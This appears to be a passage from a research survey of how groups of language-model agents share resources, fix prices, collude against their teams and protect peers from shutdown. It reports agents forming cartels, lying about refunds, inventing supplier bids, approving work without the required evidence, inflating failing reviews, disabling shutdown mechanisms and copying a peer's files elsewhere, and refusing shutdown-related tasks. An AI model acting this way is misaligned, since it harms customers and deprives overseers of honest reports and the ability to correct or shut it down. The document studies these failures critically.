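With the individual goal, no agent donated any energy. With the collective goal, Gemma4-E4B used 29% of its turns to donate, mostly to revive the two larger agents. Those agents wrote more and used more energy than they earned, so they soon ran out again. Sharing moved active time from the efficient agents to the inefficient ones and hardly changed the total. A group trying to maximise its energy would have considered whether the recipients could earn back the donations.

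In the normal game, agents also used tokens to recommend actions to one another before each round. When the researchers removed this step, agents with the collective goal chose the same job as another agent about 21 times per run instead of 9. But they saved so many tokens that the two larger agents stayed active for 30.0 and 23.6 rounds, much longer than in the normal game. A larger reward for avoiding such clashes could reverse the result. The experiment used small models and only five runs per setting, so the details may not carry over to other groups.

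### Strategies that spread because they win

People also choose which agents to use, and may choose those that take the most. To simulate this, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked language models for strategies with an "exploitative" or a "collective" attitude. The models wrote these as programs in advance, and the programs then played the games. Simulating large groups this way takes little computation, but the players can't talk or rethink their approach during a game.

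The first version of the study, from February 2026, used six models and simulated the choices of 512 users:

1. Each user starts with one of the models and one of the two attitudes, in equal numbers, and receives a matching strategy.
2. The simulation puts the strategies into random groups of 4 or 64 until each has played four games.
3. The 64 users with the highest payoffs keep what they have.
4. Every other user copies somebody's model and attitude. The higher a user's payoff, the more likely others are to copy it.
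5. One time in ten, a copied choice changes at random. The copiers then receive new strategies.
6. The process repeats until one combination has 75% of users, or for 200 generations.

Suppose four players have 1 unit each, and two of them contribute theirs to a pool that is doubled and split equally among all four. Each contributor ends up with 1 and each free rider with 2, so others are twice as likely to copy a free rider. But in a group of four contributors each player gets 2, while in a group of four free riders each gets 1. Cooperation therefore has the advantage when groups compete, provided that some groups consist entirely of cooperators. If half of all players cooperate and groups form by chance, one in 16 groups of four will meet this condition. Groups of 64 practically never will.

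In groups of 64, an exploitative combination won each of the 300 runs across three games. In groups of four, exploitative combinations also won the public goods game and a game about averting a disaster, but collective ones won all 100 runs of a common-pool game like the fishery. In that game, one player that takes double shrinks the next round's stock by about 16% in a group of four but by less than 1% in a group of 64, so each player in the larger group has less reason to think its own restraint matters.

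Willis and colleagues also reported that newer models tended to give worse outcomes than older ones when the prompt put individual gain first. Part of the reason may be that older models didn't follow the prompt. Mistral 7B, a small model, wrote similar strategies whichever attitude the prompt asked for, so the strategies meant to be exploitative weren't very exploitative. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote highly exploitative strategies on request, but its collective strategies were the only ones to get the best possible result from the common pool at every group size. A revised version of the study keeps Claude Haiku 4.5, replaces the other five models with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, and no longer includes the claim about model age.

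The revised version still finds a large effect of group size, but small groups do better. In one set of runs, groups of four captured 90% of the possible gain from the common pool and groups of 64 captured 14%. Both versions leave out the cost of switching and assume that users see one another's payoffs and copy what works.

### Cooperation through reputation

Selection doesn't always favour greedy agents. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied 12 agents playing a donor game, in which each starts with 10 units. The agents play in pairs each round. One agent in each pair may give up some of its units, and the other receives twice the amount given. No two agents meet more than once, so a donor can't expect its partner to repay it, but it can see how that partner has recently treated others.

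After 12 rounds, the six richest agents stayed, and six new ones read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This went on for ten generations. Groups running Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended up with the highest scores, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o, whose agents became less and less trusting. Results also varied a lot between runs of the same model, depending partly on the agents' starting strategies.

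Generosity can pay here if agents give only to those with a good record. In a simple model of this rule, it holds up against free riders when

$$qb > c$$

where *c* is the cost of a gift, *b* its value to the recipient, and *q* the chance that the donor knows the recipient's record. Gifts double in this game, so donors need to know the record more than half of the time. The rule has a weakness, because agents that give to everybody do just as well as agents that check, and once they are common, free riders can return. The Claude agents developed strategies that also looked at how a partner's earlier partners had behaved.

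All of these models are old, so the ranking is weak evidence about their successors. The difference between the games applies better to newer models. A donor can refuse one free rider and still help everyone else, but an agent fishing in a lake can't exclude a free rider this way, because the free rider can catch whatever fish the agent leaves. In the revised version of Willis and colleagues' study, players also didn't know who had taken too much, only how many had.

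### From games to working agents

Whether these results apply to a deployed group depends first on its instructions. The households had a private goal, and researchers prompted for the exploitative strategies. A team of coding agents with one operator and one deadline is more like the collective setting of the Energy Society, where the problem was that agents gave carelessly. Agents that work for different customers and share one provider's servers are more like the fishermen.

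Small changes in wording can matter as much as the goal. In one of Rehm's tests, agents voted on a law that would remove the voter itself, and their approval rate ranged from 2.5% to 91% depending on a single added sentence. In another test, the same law passed 8% of the time when its preview named the agent that would be removed immediately, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. Willis and colleagues found that in the common-pool game, strategies written for the word "collective" were closer to the selfish ones than to those written for "altruistic", "benevolent" or "prosocial". A score from one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how cooperative a model is in general.

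The idea that reasoning makes models selfish rests largely on comparisons between different models, such as o1-mini and Llama in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' public goods game. Varying the amount of reasoning within one model is a cleaner test, and the results are mixed. With more reasoning, Gemini's shortfall in the scarcest energy setting fell from 0.455 to 0.102, while GPT's and Grok's did not change significantly. In Rehm's shrinking lake experiment, reasoning raised the number of groups that avoided starvation from 1 to 11 out of 40, but all 11 did so by removing members. More reasoning can help a group work out how much use its resource can sustain, but the group may then remove members to stay within that limit.

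Real resource pools also behave differently from a lake's fish stock. An hourly request allowance resets in full however much the agents used, so overuse causes a queue but doesn't reduce later allowances. A fixed budget of money isn't replenished, so restraint can only make it last longer. An operator can also cap each agent's spending, which removes much of the incentive to overuse the pool. The fishery comparison fits best where heavy use damages the source itself, such as when a website blocks a whole group of agents because a few of them sent too many requests.

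## How competing agents come to fix prices

An agent that can keep to a catch limit in a shared fishery can probably also keep to a minimum price, but refusing to go below that price makes its customers pay more.

### When a high price holds

In Bertrand competition, *n* sellers offer the same product and customers buy from whoever is cheapest. If all the sellers charge what a monopolist would, each earns an equal share of the monopoly profit *M*, or *M*/*n* a round. A seller that cuts its price by a penny takes every customer and earns almost all of *M*. It can do this only once, because the others then cut their prices until nobody makes a profit.

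Let δ be the weight a seller gives to the next round compared with this one. Keeping the price high is worth at least as much as undercutting when

$$\frac{M}{n}\left(1+\delta+\delta^2+\dots\right)=\frac{M}{n(1-\delta)}\;\ge\; M, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\;\ge\;1-\frac{1}{n}$$

The weight δ must be at least 0.67 with three sellers and 0.875 with eight. If δ is the chance of another round, undercutting stops being profitable once a seller expects at least as many rounds as there are sellers.

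The condition applies when the others respond in the next round. If they take one round longer to notice, the undercutter collects *M* twice, and δ must be at least √(1 − 1/*n*).

| Sellers | Each one's share of the profit | Minimum δ if rivals respond after one round | Minimum δ if they respond after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 33% | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 0.875 | 0.94 |

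A public list of everyone's prices can therefore help a cartel as well as its customers, because it exposes a price cut at once.

Agents don't always keep their price-fixing agreements. A TechCrunch article quoted by the blogger Reece (2026) describes a test by Andon Labs, a company that has language models run simulated vending machine businesses. Three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and when the other two agreed, it lowered its own price to $2.14.

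Suppose the three would together sell 300 bottles a week. Sol would earn $65 a week by keeping its word. If it undercut the others, it could sell all 300 and earn $192 that week, $127 more. If the others then sold at cost, Sol would forgo $65 in every later week, and after two of those weeks it would have lost more than it gained by undercutting.

However, the formula assumes that the undercutter has enough stock to serve the whole market, and Sol had told its rivals that all three of them would sell out within a couple of days. If that was true, undercutting gained Sol little except faster sales, since a machine that would sell out anyway earns a cent less on each bottle by undercutting.

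### From trial and error to language models

Concern about pricing software is older than language-model agents. Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied simple learning programs that set prices in a simulated market. The programs couldn't communicate. They tried different prices and kept a running estimate of what each was worth. After a very large number of rounds, they had learned to collude tacitly. They charged prices above the competitive level, and they answered a price cut with a temporary price war before gradually returning to high prices.

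Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had language-model agents set prices in competition with one another. The agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level, partly because of concern about price wars. Language models presumably learn that undercutting leads to retaliation from the many examples in their training text, so they don't have to discover it by trial and error.

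Fish and colleagues also found that seemingly harmless phrases in the prompt substantially changed how high prices went. This makes it hard for an operator to tell what prices its instructions will lead to, and two shops whose instructions look equally innocent could end up with quite different prices.

Models also differ widely in how much they collude. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) compared nine of them in a market with two sellers, where a positive score means collusion and a negative one means destructive competition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 0.98, and GPT-5 scored 0.56. All the open-source models scored below −0.4, and Llama-3.1 8B scored −2.2. These low scores are weak evidence of good character, because an agent that undercuts until the business loses money may just be bad at setting prices.

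The wording of the prompt mattered here too. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.72 with one prompt, which looks like collusion, and 0.02 with another, which looks like ordinary competition.

*Faithful yet Collusive* also scored how faithfully each model's written reasoning reflected the way it set prices. It found no significant relation between this score and collusion, though a comparison of nine models could easily miss a moderate one. GPT-5 had the most faithful reasoning of the nine and a clearly collusive score, so faithful reasoning and high prices can go together. An agent can accurately write "I will match the competitor's price" without mentioning collusion.

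### Sellers that share a model

The condition on δ shows when a high price can last, but not how sellers arrive at one. Many prices could satisfy it, so the sellers have to settle on one, and each has to expect the others to keep to it. Copies of the same model with similar instructions may coordinate this way more easily, because they are likely to choose the same price and respond to a price cut in the same way.

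Copies may also gain less from undercutting. Suppose that whenever one seller cuts its price, there is a chance *q* that all the others make the same cut in the same round. The undercutter then gets only its usual share instead of the whole market. If a seller takes this into account, the condition becomes

$$\delta \;\ge\; 1-\frac{1}{n(1-q)+q}$$

When *q* is one half, the minimum weight falls from 0.67 to 0.50 for three sellers and from 0.875 to about 0.78 for eight. If the copies always change their prices together, undercutting is never profitable.

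This argument works only if agents treat their own choice as evidence of what the other copies will do, and they may not. The copies in Anthropic's prisoner's dilemma all defected.

*LLM Collusion*, a theory paper from January 2026, describes another way a shared model can raise prices. Two sellers take pricing advice from the same language model, which its developer keeps retraining. The outcome depends on how consistently the model's answers follow its underlying leaning. Prices end up competitive if consistency is below a certain level, but high prices can persist above it.

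A made-up example shows where such a threshold comes from. Each week the model leans towards a high or a low price with equal probability, and two sellers separately ask it what to charge. They earn 10 each if both charge the high price and 4 each if both charge the low one. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 12 and the other earns nothing.

| How often the two get the same answer | Average profit after "high" | Average profit after "low" |
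|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| 67% | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 90% | 9.0 | 4.8 |

When the two sellers get unrelated answers, "low" earns more, so retraining on the results would push the model towards low prices. When they get the same answer more than two thirds of the time, "high" earns more, and retraining would push it towards high prices. Neither seller has to punish anybody or even know that the other uses the same model. Operators normally have good reasons to want consistent answers, so they can easily cause this kind of collusion by accident. The effect depends on how the developer retrains the model, and the example doesn't show how often real developers train on their customers' profits.

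### Anthropic's pricing game

In August 2026, Anthropic put three to eight agents in a Bertrand pricing game, gave them all the same wholesale price, and had each maximise its own profit.

In one version, the agents had a private channel and began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent pointed out that they all paid 10 wholesale, so a price war would only reduce everyone's margin, and offered to coordinate who would serve which niche. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors. Dividing up niches is a separate form of collusion, because sellers that stay out of one another's niches don't need to agree on a price.

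In another version, Anthropic removed all direct communication between the agents. The agents could still see one another's prices on a public listings board, and they matched those prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too.

Matching prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, though. Under Bertrand competition, sellers with the same costs should also end up charging the same price, equal to their cost. If that cost is 10, eight agents all charging 10 are giving customers the best possible deal, and only a higher shared price, such as 18, points to a cartel. Anthropic doesn't report the prices, the number of runs or the models used in this game. The version with the private channel is much more convincing because the agents stated what they were agreeing to.

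The result is consistent with the calculation. Eight sellers can sustain a fixed price only if they put a high weight on future profits (a high δ). But a public board exposes a price cut at once, and agents in a short experiment have no rent to pay or shareholders to satisfy, so they have little reason to take profits early. Comparing groups that run one model with groups that run several would show how much of the agreement came from similarity between the agents.

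### Markets where agents can talk

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* studied agents in a simulated double auction, where buyers and sellers both make offers and negotiate continuously. It defined collusion as secretive cooperation that harms another party. Sellers colluded more when they could communicate directly. The tendency to collude varied between models and changed when an authority figure watched the agents or pressed them to hurry.

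An informal experiment on the discussion site LessWrong, *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, compared 13 models from several developers. Each game had three buyers, three sellers and eight rounds. Every agent was instructed to maximise its profit over the whole session. The agents could message one another, but the prompt didn't suggest what to write and told them they could stay silent.

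Sellers used the messages to propose minimum prices and tell one another not to undercut. Some also took turns making the sale. In one game, a seller running o4-mini announced that it would ask 79 and told the others to ask 80 or more so that it would get the sale. A different seller would go next. Taking turns solves a problem that the simple formula leaves out, which is that a seller that gets nothing this week has a reason to cheat unless it trusts that its turn will come.

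Another model, o3, read the logs and gave each a score out of 10 for illegal conduct. The share of games that scored 7 or more ranged from 19% to 75%:

| Model | Games scored 7 or higher |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 75% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71% |
| o4-mini | 62% |
| o3 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4, without reasoning | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 23% |
| Grok 3 Beta, without reasoning | 19% |

All of these models are old, and the ranking doesn't deserve much weight, because one of the models compared was also the judge and only some could reason at length before acting. The scores also measure what the agents wrote to one another, and the post doesn't compare their profits with those of agents that couldn't exchange messages. An agent could get a high score by repeatedly calling for a price floor, even if the others ignored it and buyers paid no more.

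In games where agents could message only the other side of the market, sellers made deals with buyers. A seller running Claude Opus 4 repeatedly arranged to ask 40 while its partner bid 64, and they traded at 52, the midpoint. This is less clearly collusion, because buyers and sellers normally agree on prices and the main losers would be rivals whom the pair had shut out. The midpoint rule, which is unrealistic according to the post, let two agents choose an exact price while making offers that were almost certain to match.

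### Cartels among vending machines

Andon Labs' Vending-Bench lasts much longer than these games. In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, manages stock and sets prices. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can message each other.

Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices in the Arena. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview behaved similarly. These models also lied about paying refunds and used their control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

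Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 gives a partial explanation. Opus 4.7 had been trained in business skills and robustness against adversarial agents, and Anthropic found that this training had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. Anthropic removed it for Opus 4.8. The passage doesn't mention cartels, but Anderson links them to the same training and writes that the behaviours disappeared after its removal.

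Andon Labs found none of the earlier deceptive or power-seeking behaviour in Opus 4.8, but the model still joined price cartels, though less often than its predecessors. In one run, it considered whether another agent might report it for collusion, concluded that the simulation allowed price coordination, and agreed to coordinate. It then raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also often threatened price wars against agents that didn't keep to the agreed price. The condition on δ depends on this kind of punishment.

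The change in training may have reduced collusion, but comparing two releases can't establish this, because other things about the models changed too. The change also seems to have lowered the model's earnings. At the highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 ended the year with an average of $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. Anthropic says the newer model fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals. But part of the gap came from the reasoning setting, since Opus 4.8 made $5,787 with less reasoning. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning filled up the model's memory and forced it to summarise its past more often.

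Claude Fable 5 moved back towards the older models' behaviour. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena runs in which Fable 5 was the only model that proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, chance would still produce a gap this large about one time in ten.

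Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more opportunities to collude. Even allowing for this, it wrote about coordination more than twice as often.

Fable 5 colluded but finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena, even though GPT-5.5 had refused every offer to collude. A cartel that leaves out one seller is weak because customers can buy from that seller instead. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 set a record average balance of $11,182 while engaging in another form of misconduct, inventing bids from suppliers.

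### Whether the agents were only following instructions

One objection to all these results is that the agents did what they were told. They were instructed to seek profit, and fixing prices can be the most profitable strategy. The simulations also gave them ways to contact rivals. In the LessWrong experiment, the agents were also told that a separate system handled risk checks, which they could easily have taken to mean that they didn't need to consider the law. Some of the Claude models also identified the setting as a simulation, where no real customer would pay the higher price.

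But nobody told the agents to agree prices with their rivals. A sales manager who is told to maximise profit and fixes prices with competitors can't blame the instruction. The instruction also didn't determine what the agents would do, since GPT-5.5 had the same opportunity as Opus 4.8 in the Arena and turned it down. Fable 5 stated early in one run that price fixing was unethical and illegal, even in a simulation. Later in the same run, it considered a pricing agreement that it could pass off as "market stabilization", which shows it understood that its operator's goal didn't make the agreement acceptable.

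The reasons agents give for refusing also matter, because a model that refuses out of fear of punishment may collude when it thinks nobody is watching. Andon Labs observed that Opus 4.8 seemed to fear punishment when it refused to act unethically, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that ethics and integrity mattered more than gains from collusion.

Yet Sonnet 4.5 had the highest collusion score of the models in *Faithful yet Collusive*. The experiments had different rules and prompts, so the results don't directly contradict each other. They suggest that a model can reject an openly proposed cartel and still keep prices high when it only has to watch the other seller.

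In that situation there may be no agreement, so replying that nobody asked for one is a weaker defense. A seller can see its rivals' prices and decide not to start a price war without promising anything, and American competition law generally doesn't forbid this. Customers still pay as much as they would if the sellers had exchanged messages.

The LessWrong post proposes a test in which the prompt tells agents to obey competition law and not to coordinate prices. The test could show whether agents with a message channel obey the rule, look for loopholes or give up some profit. Agents with only a public price board could follow the letter of the ban on agreements and still match one another's prices exactly.

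## How agents on one team collude against their task

Collusion on a team means that some members coordinate to serve a second aim and the common result suffers. Team members are meant to cooperate, so two of them planning together is not suspicious in itself, as a private agreement between competing sellers would be. To recognise collusion, an observer has to know how well the team would have done without it.

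### Measuring what a coalition costs the team

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, used tasks where a computer can calculate this. Agents shared out software jobs, scheduled meetings or arranged hospital transfers. Each agent controls some of the choices, and every combination of choices has a known score *F*. If *x*\* is the best combination, and a coalition *S* chooses *x*<sub>S</sub> while the other agents choose *x*<sub>−S</sub>, the team's regret is

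$$\Delta = F(x^{*}) - F(x_S, x_{-S})$$

Suppose three agents must divide three jobs, one each. The table shows how many points each agent would earn for each job, and the team's score is the sum of the points its agents earn.

| | Database crash | Login page | User manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Agent B | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Agent C | 1 | 3 | 7 |

The team does best when A fixes the crash, B does the login page and C writes the manual, which scores 17 in total. But if A and B agree that A will take the login page and B the manual, each of them gets 6 points instead of 5, and C has to fix the crash. The total falls to 13, a regret of 4. The worst possible allocation scores 7, so the team loses 4 of the 10 points between the best and worst outcomes, a normalised regret of 0.4.

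Nakamura and colleagues describe how far a coalition has drifted from its task by the weight λ it puts on its own aim, with the remaining 1 − λ on the team's. A and B together gain 2 points from the deal and the team loses 4, so they prefer it when 2λ > 4(1 − λ), or λ > 2/3. An auditor can use λ to describe the agents' behaviour, but the agents don't calculate it.

Nakamura and colleagues compared each team with a control team that had no private channel, because A and B could have caused the same regret without colluding, by misreading the table.

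A coalition can also benefit its members while leaving the team's total almost unchanged. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies could usually benefit themselves while the team's regret stayed as low as in honest runs. To detect this, the researchers calculated how much each agent could have gained by changing only its own choice. A coalition has an advantage if outsiders could have gained more than its members.

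This second measure detects a coalition that misleads an outsider, but can miss one that leaves an outsider with no good options. Suppose two agents that pick the same job earn nothing for it. Once A and B have taken the login page and the manual, the crash is C's best option, so the measure shows no advantage for the coalition even though C lost 6 points.

### Plans that agents don't carry out

The researchers gave two members of each team a private channel and tested 19 models. They left some pairs with only their ordinary instructions and told others to maximise their joint reward.

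| | Models whose coalition advantage rose | Models whose messages became clearly more collusive |
|---|---|---|
| Private channel only | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Private channel and orders to favour the pair | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The bottom row mostly shows that models follow instructions. The top row would be more worrying, because nobody asked those agents to favour each other, but the evidence is weak. If the channel had no effect and each model's score was equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more would rise about one time in three. A private channel also lets two agents exchange more information, which could help them even if they weren't colluding. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate this effect from that of secrecy. In one message from such a pair, an agent claims a job that suits its skills and suggests that the two avoid duplicating work, as a good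 teammate would.

Researchers also found "collusion on paper", in which agents plan to collude in their messages but often don't take the actions needed to carry out the plan. One reason may be that the agents don't control enough to succeed on their own. Hospital department agents that tried to benefit themselves discreetly, without the supply agent's help, earned much less than they could have.

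Colluders can also interfere with each other. In the software task, some coalitions tried to influence the others by claiming authority or trading favours. In the worst cases, this more than doubled the coalition's own regret because its members all went for the same attractive job.

An agent that writes a plan to collude has gone along with the scheme, at least in words. It might carry out the plan if it had more control, so the lack of damage is only partly reassuring. But a model told to favour its partner may just be writing messages that fit its instructions, so neither messages nor results reliably reveal collusion.

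### Approving work without the evidence

Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, studied pairs of agents that reviewed each other's work. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, reused this setup and described it in detail.

Each pair played ten episodes. In every episode, both agents completed a task, such as checking code or searching data, exchanged messages, and then accepted or rejected each other's work. The rule allowed them to accept only after receiving the partner's complete log, a record of everything it had done with its tools. But each agent could send only five messages of 200 characters, and logs typically ran from 3,000 to 17,000 characters, so following the rule meant rejecting the work.

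The reward favoured breaking the rule. The pair earned 10 points each time an agent correctly judged whether its partner's work was right. If the partner is right with probability *p*, accepting earns 10*p* points on average and rejecting earns 10(1 − *p*), so the advantage of accepting grows as the partner becomes more accurate. In Luo and colleagues' runs, *p* was about 0.87, so accepting would earn 8.7 points on average and rejecting 1.3. Over ten episodes with two verdicts each, a pair that always accepts can expect 174 points, while a pair that follows the rule can expect only 26.

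The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reports that, across ten models, the two agents broke the rule together at least once in 94% of sequences, and in 66% of all episodes. Breaking it together became a habit in 79% of sequences. Luo and colleagues calculated rates for each model from ten of the original 50 sequences. These rates ranged from 14% of episodes for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

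According to Rzeczpospolita, pairs reached this point in three ways:

- **Open negotiation.** The agents agreed in their messages to accept each other's work. Gemini 3.7 Flash did this in 90% of attempts.
- **Imitation.** One agent accepted without the log and earned points, and the other then lowered its standards too. This was typical of GPT-5.6 Luna, at 62.5%.
- **Silent convergence.** Both agents separately decided to ignore the rule. Claude Opus 4.6 did this most, at 68%.

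The agents' private notes show how they persuaded themselves to accept work without the log. After each episode, an agent learned whether its verdict had been right and wrote a note to itself. An agent that had followed the rule by rejecting the work usually learned that its verdict was "wrong", because the partner's work was usually correct. Luo and colleagues found that all 100 Claude Opus 4.6 agents they examined wrote a note loosening the rule before first accepting without the log. Agents that were still rejecting accepted in the next episode 97.2% of the time after writing such a note, and never after any other kind.

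### Whether breaking an unworkable rule is collusion

These agents were arguably only coping with a badly designed rule that made every review end in rejection, even though most of the work was correct. A human reviewer would probably ask for a higher message limit, but in the game the agents could only accept or reject.

However, the agents could always have obeyed the rule by rejecting the work. They would have lost points, but their prompt told them to maximise their reward while complying with the rule. Luo and colleagues also ran an untrained model, Qwen3.6-27B, with enough room to send the logs. It still accepted work without the full log in 35% of its verdicts, even when reformatted logs counted as full logs. After they trained the model to base its verdicts on evidence, pairs under the original message limit broke the rule together in 1% of episodes instead of 65%, with no detectable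 loss in their own work.

Cahyono (*Sticky Collusion*, 2026) tested what keeps the behaviour going. For each of three models, he saved the histories of 15 pairs of agents at the point where both agents had twice accepted without the log. He then restarted the same histories under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents broke the rule in the episodes that followed.

| | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
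|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Separate pairs that never had a reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The reward started the behaviour, but the agents' memory kept it going after the reward stopped. Cahyono therefore thinks the agents adapted reasonably when they started, and that the real problem is that they continued without the reward.

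When he planted faulty work and told pairs that they could now send complete logs, the agents accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces, so they were still checking whether the work was right. But this test doesn't show whether they would have insisted on the full log for work that looked fine.

In another test, Cahyono stopped the reward and replaced one member of each pair with a fresh copy. The new agents never accepted without the log. The remaining agents still accepted without it in 73%, 99% and 56% of their verdicts, depending on the model, although their new partners gave them nothing in return. This looks more like a lasting belief that a summary is good enough than loyalty to a pact.

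Pairs that openly agreed to break a rule for a shared reward were colluding in the ordinary sense. When each agent loosened the rule on its own, it is more accurate to say that both learned the same bad behavior. Either way, the operator loses the benefit of the review. In Luo and colleagues' runs, with and without the tight message limit, untrained agents rejected only 25% of the defective work they reviewed.

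Cahyono's results come from one game and only from pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes, so they may overstate how persistent the behaviour is.

### Secret alliances on a shared river

The reviewing agents drifted into breaking a rule, whereas Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested whether agents would knowingly accept an unfair advantage. They offered an agent either a private message channel or secret strategic hints, told it that the tool was unfair to the others, and let it choose a partner. The tool worked only if the partner also agreed.

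Ten of 12 models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, always refused. But when a neutral description left out both the unfairness and any talk of working against the others, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90%. When the description left out only the statement that the tool was unfair, Claude still refused both tools, and Qwen still refused the channel but accepted the hints 86% of the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also refused the openly unfair offer and accepted the neutral one. These results show that a model may refuse a tool under one description and accept the same tool under another. They don't necessarily show bad intentions, since an agent has little reason to refuse a private channel if nobody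 says it will hurt anyone.

Many alliances never formed because the agents chose partners that refused. When GPT-4.1 accepted the hints, it picked Claude as its partner 97% of the time, and Claude turned it down.

The researchers then studied how such alliances affect a group in Cleanup, a game in which four agents collect apples from a shared orchard next to a river. Pollution builds up in the river, and above a certain level apples stop growing. Somebody has to spend turns cleaning, so agents are tempted to free-ride, as in the public goods game. An agent can also freeze a neighbour for five steps.

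After two agents formed an alliance, the other two almost stopped cleaning the river, and their scores largely levelled off. The allies could coordinate their attacks and spare each other, so they may have kept freezing the other two. The allies continued to earn rewards, so the river must have stayed clean enough for apples to grow.

Zeng and Rudzicz measured how evenly the agents shared the rewards:

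$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}|W_i - W_j|}{2n\sum_i W_i}$$

Here *n* is the number of agents and *W* is an agent's total score over all games. *E* is 1 when every agent earns the same. It was 0.937 without secret tools, 0.670 with the private channel and 0.786 with the hints. If the two allies had equal scores, and so did the two outsiders, each ally earned almost five times as much as each outsider with the private channel and 2.5 times as much with the hints.

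This measure shows how the agents divided the apples but not how many they collected, so we can't tell from it whether the group as a whole lost. The games also used small, old models and only three random seeds. An agent that follows a hint to favour its partner is partly just following instructions. The private channel is better evidence because the agents wrote their own messages.

### Managers that protect the agents they review

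An agent can also work against its task to help another agent that hasn't asked for help. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports on a study from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz in which one agent reviewed another's performance or managed the files that contained the other model. The agent could learn from documents it came across that doing the job properly would get the other agent shut down.

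All seven models in the study sometimes protected the peer by raising failing scores above the shutdown threshold, changing settings to disable the shutdown, or copying the peer's files to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown in 99.7% of trials when it had previously worked well with the peer. Agents also protected peers they had got on badly with, though less often. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused tasks that would lead to the shutdown, called them unethical, and argued that the peer should have a chance to appeal.

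In earlier experiments, models tried to save themselves largely because the prompts stressed the importance of the goal, according to research by Google DeepMind. Dawn Song, who led the new study, told Kahn that her team's prompts did not do this. But a fictional company that shuts down an agent after one bad review is still a dramatic setup, and the researchers list role-playing as one possible explanation for the models' behavior. Others are patterns in the training data, safety training that makes a model too reluctant to harm anything, and a real motive to preserve its peers.

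This isn't quite collusion, because the protected agent didn't take part in a plan. But an inflated review misleads the operator just as much whether or not the two agents agreed on it. Open refusal is less harmful because the operator knows that the review hasn't happened.

### Why safe members don't guarantee a safe group

Developers mostly test models one at a time, but Anderson argues that many safety properties of individual models don't carry over to a group. In the Berkeley and Santa Cruz study, Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when it knew that a peer existed but in 1% when it was alone, so testing it alone would have missed most of the problem.

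Corrigibility, which means that an agent lets people correct it or shut it down, may not carry over to groups. Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents can be corrigible individually but not as a group.

In a made-up example of how this could happen, two agents keep a website running. Each shuts down immediately when an operator tells it to, but also restarts its partner if the partner stops. Each passes a shutdown test when tested alone. But if an operator stops them one at a time, the first will be running again by the time the second has stopped, even though neither has disobeyed an order.

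An agent's willingness to accept correction can also depend on what it believes about the others. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) models this as a game between two agents that can always ask a human for supervision. When one agent is an adversary, the other's decision to ask for supervision depends on its beliefs about the game and about how rational the human is.

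A group can also behave worse than its members without colluding. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with teams running the same model on 12 tasks. In ten of them, a simulated consultancy advised a client on a business problem based on a real case in which American regulators had accused a company of breaking the law. For example, a regional bank wanted to raise its profits, a goal that one real lender had pursued through discriminatory lending. The other two tasks were to build software that recommends news and software that decides which hospital patients to treat.

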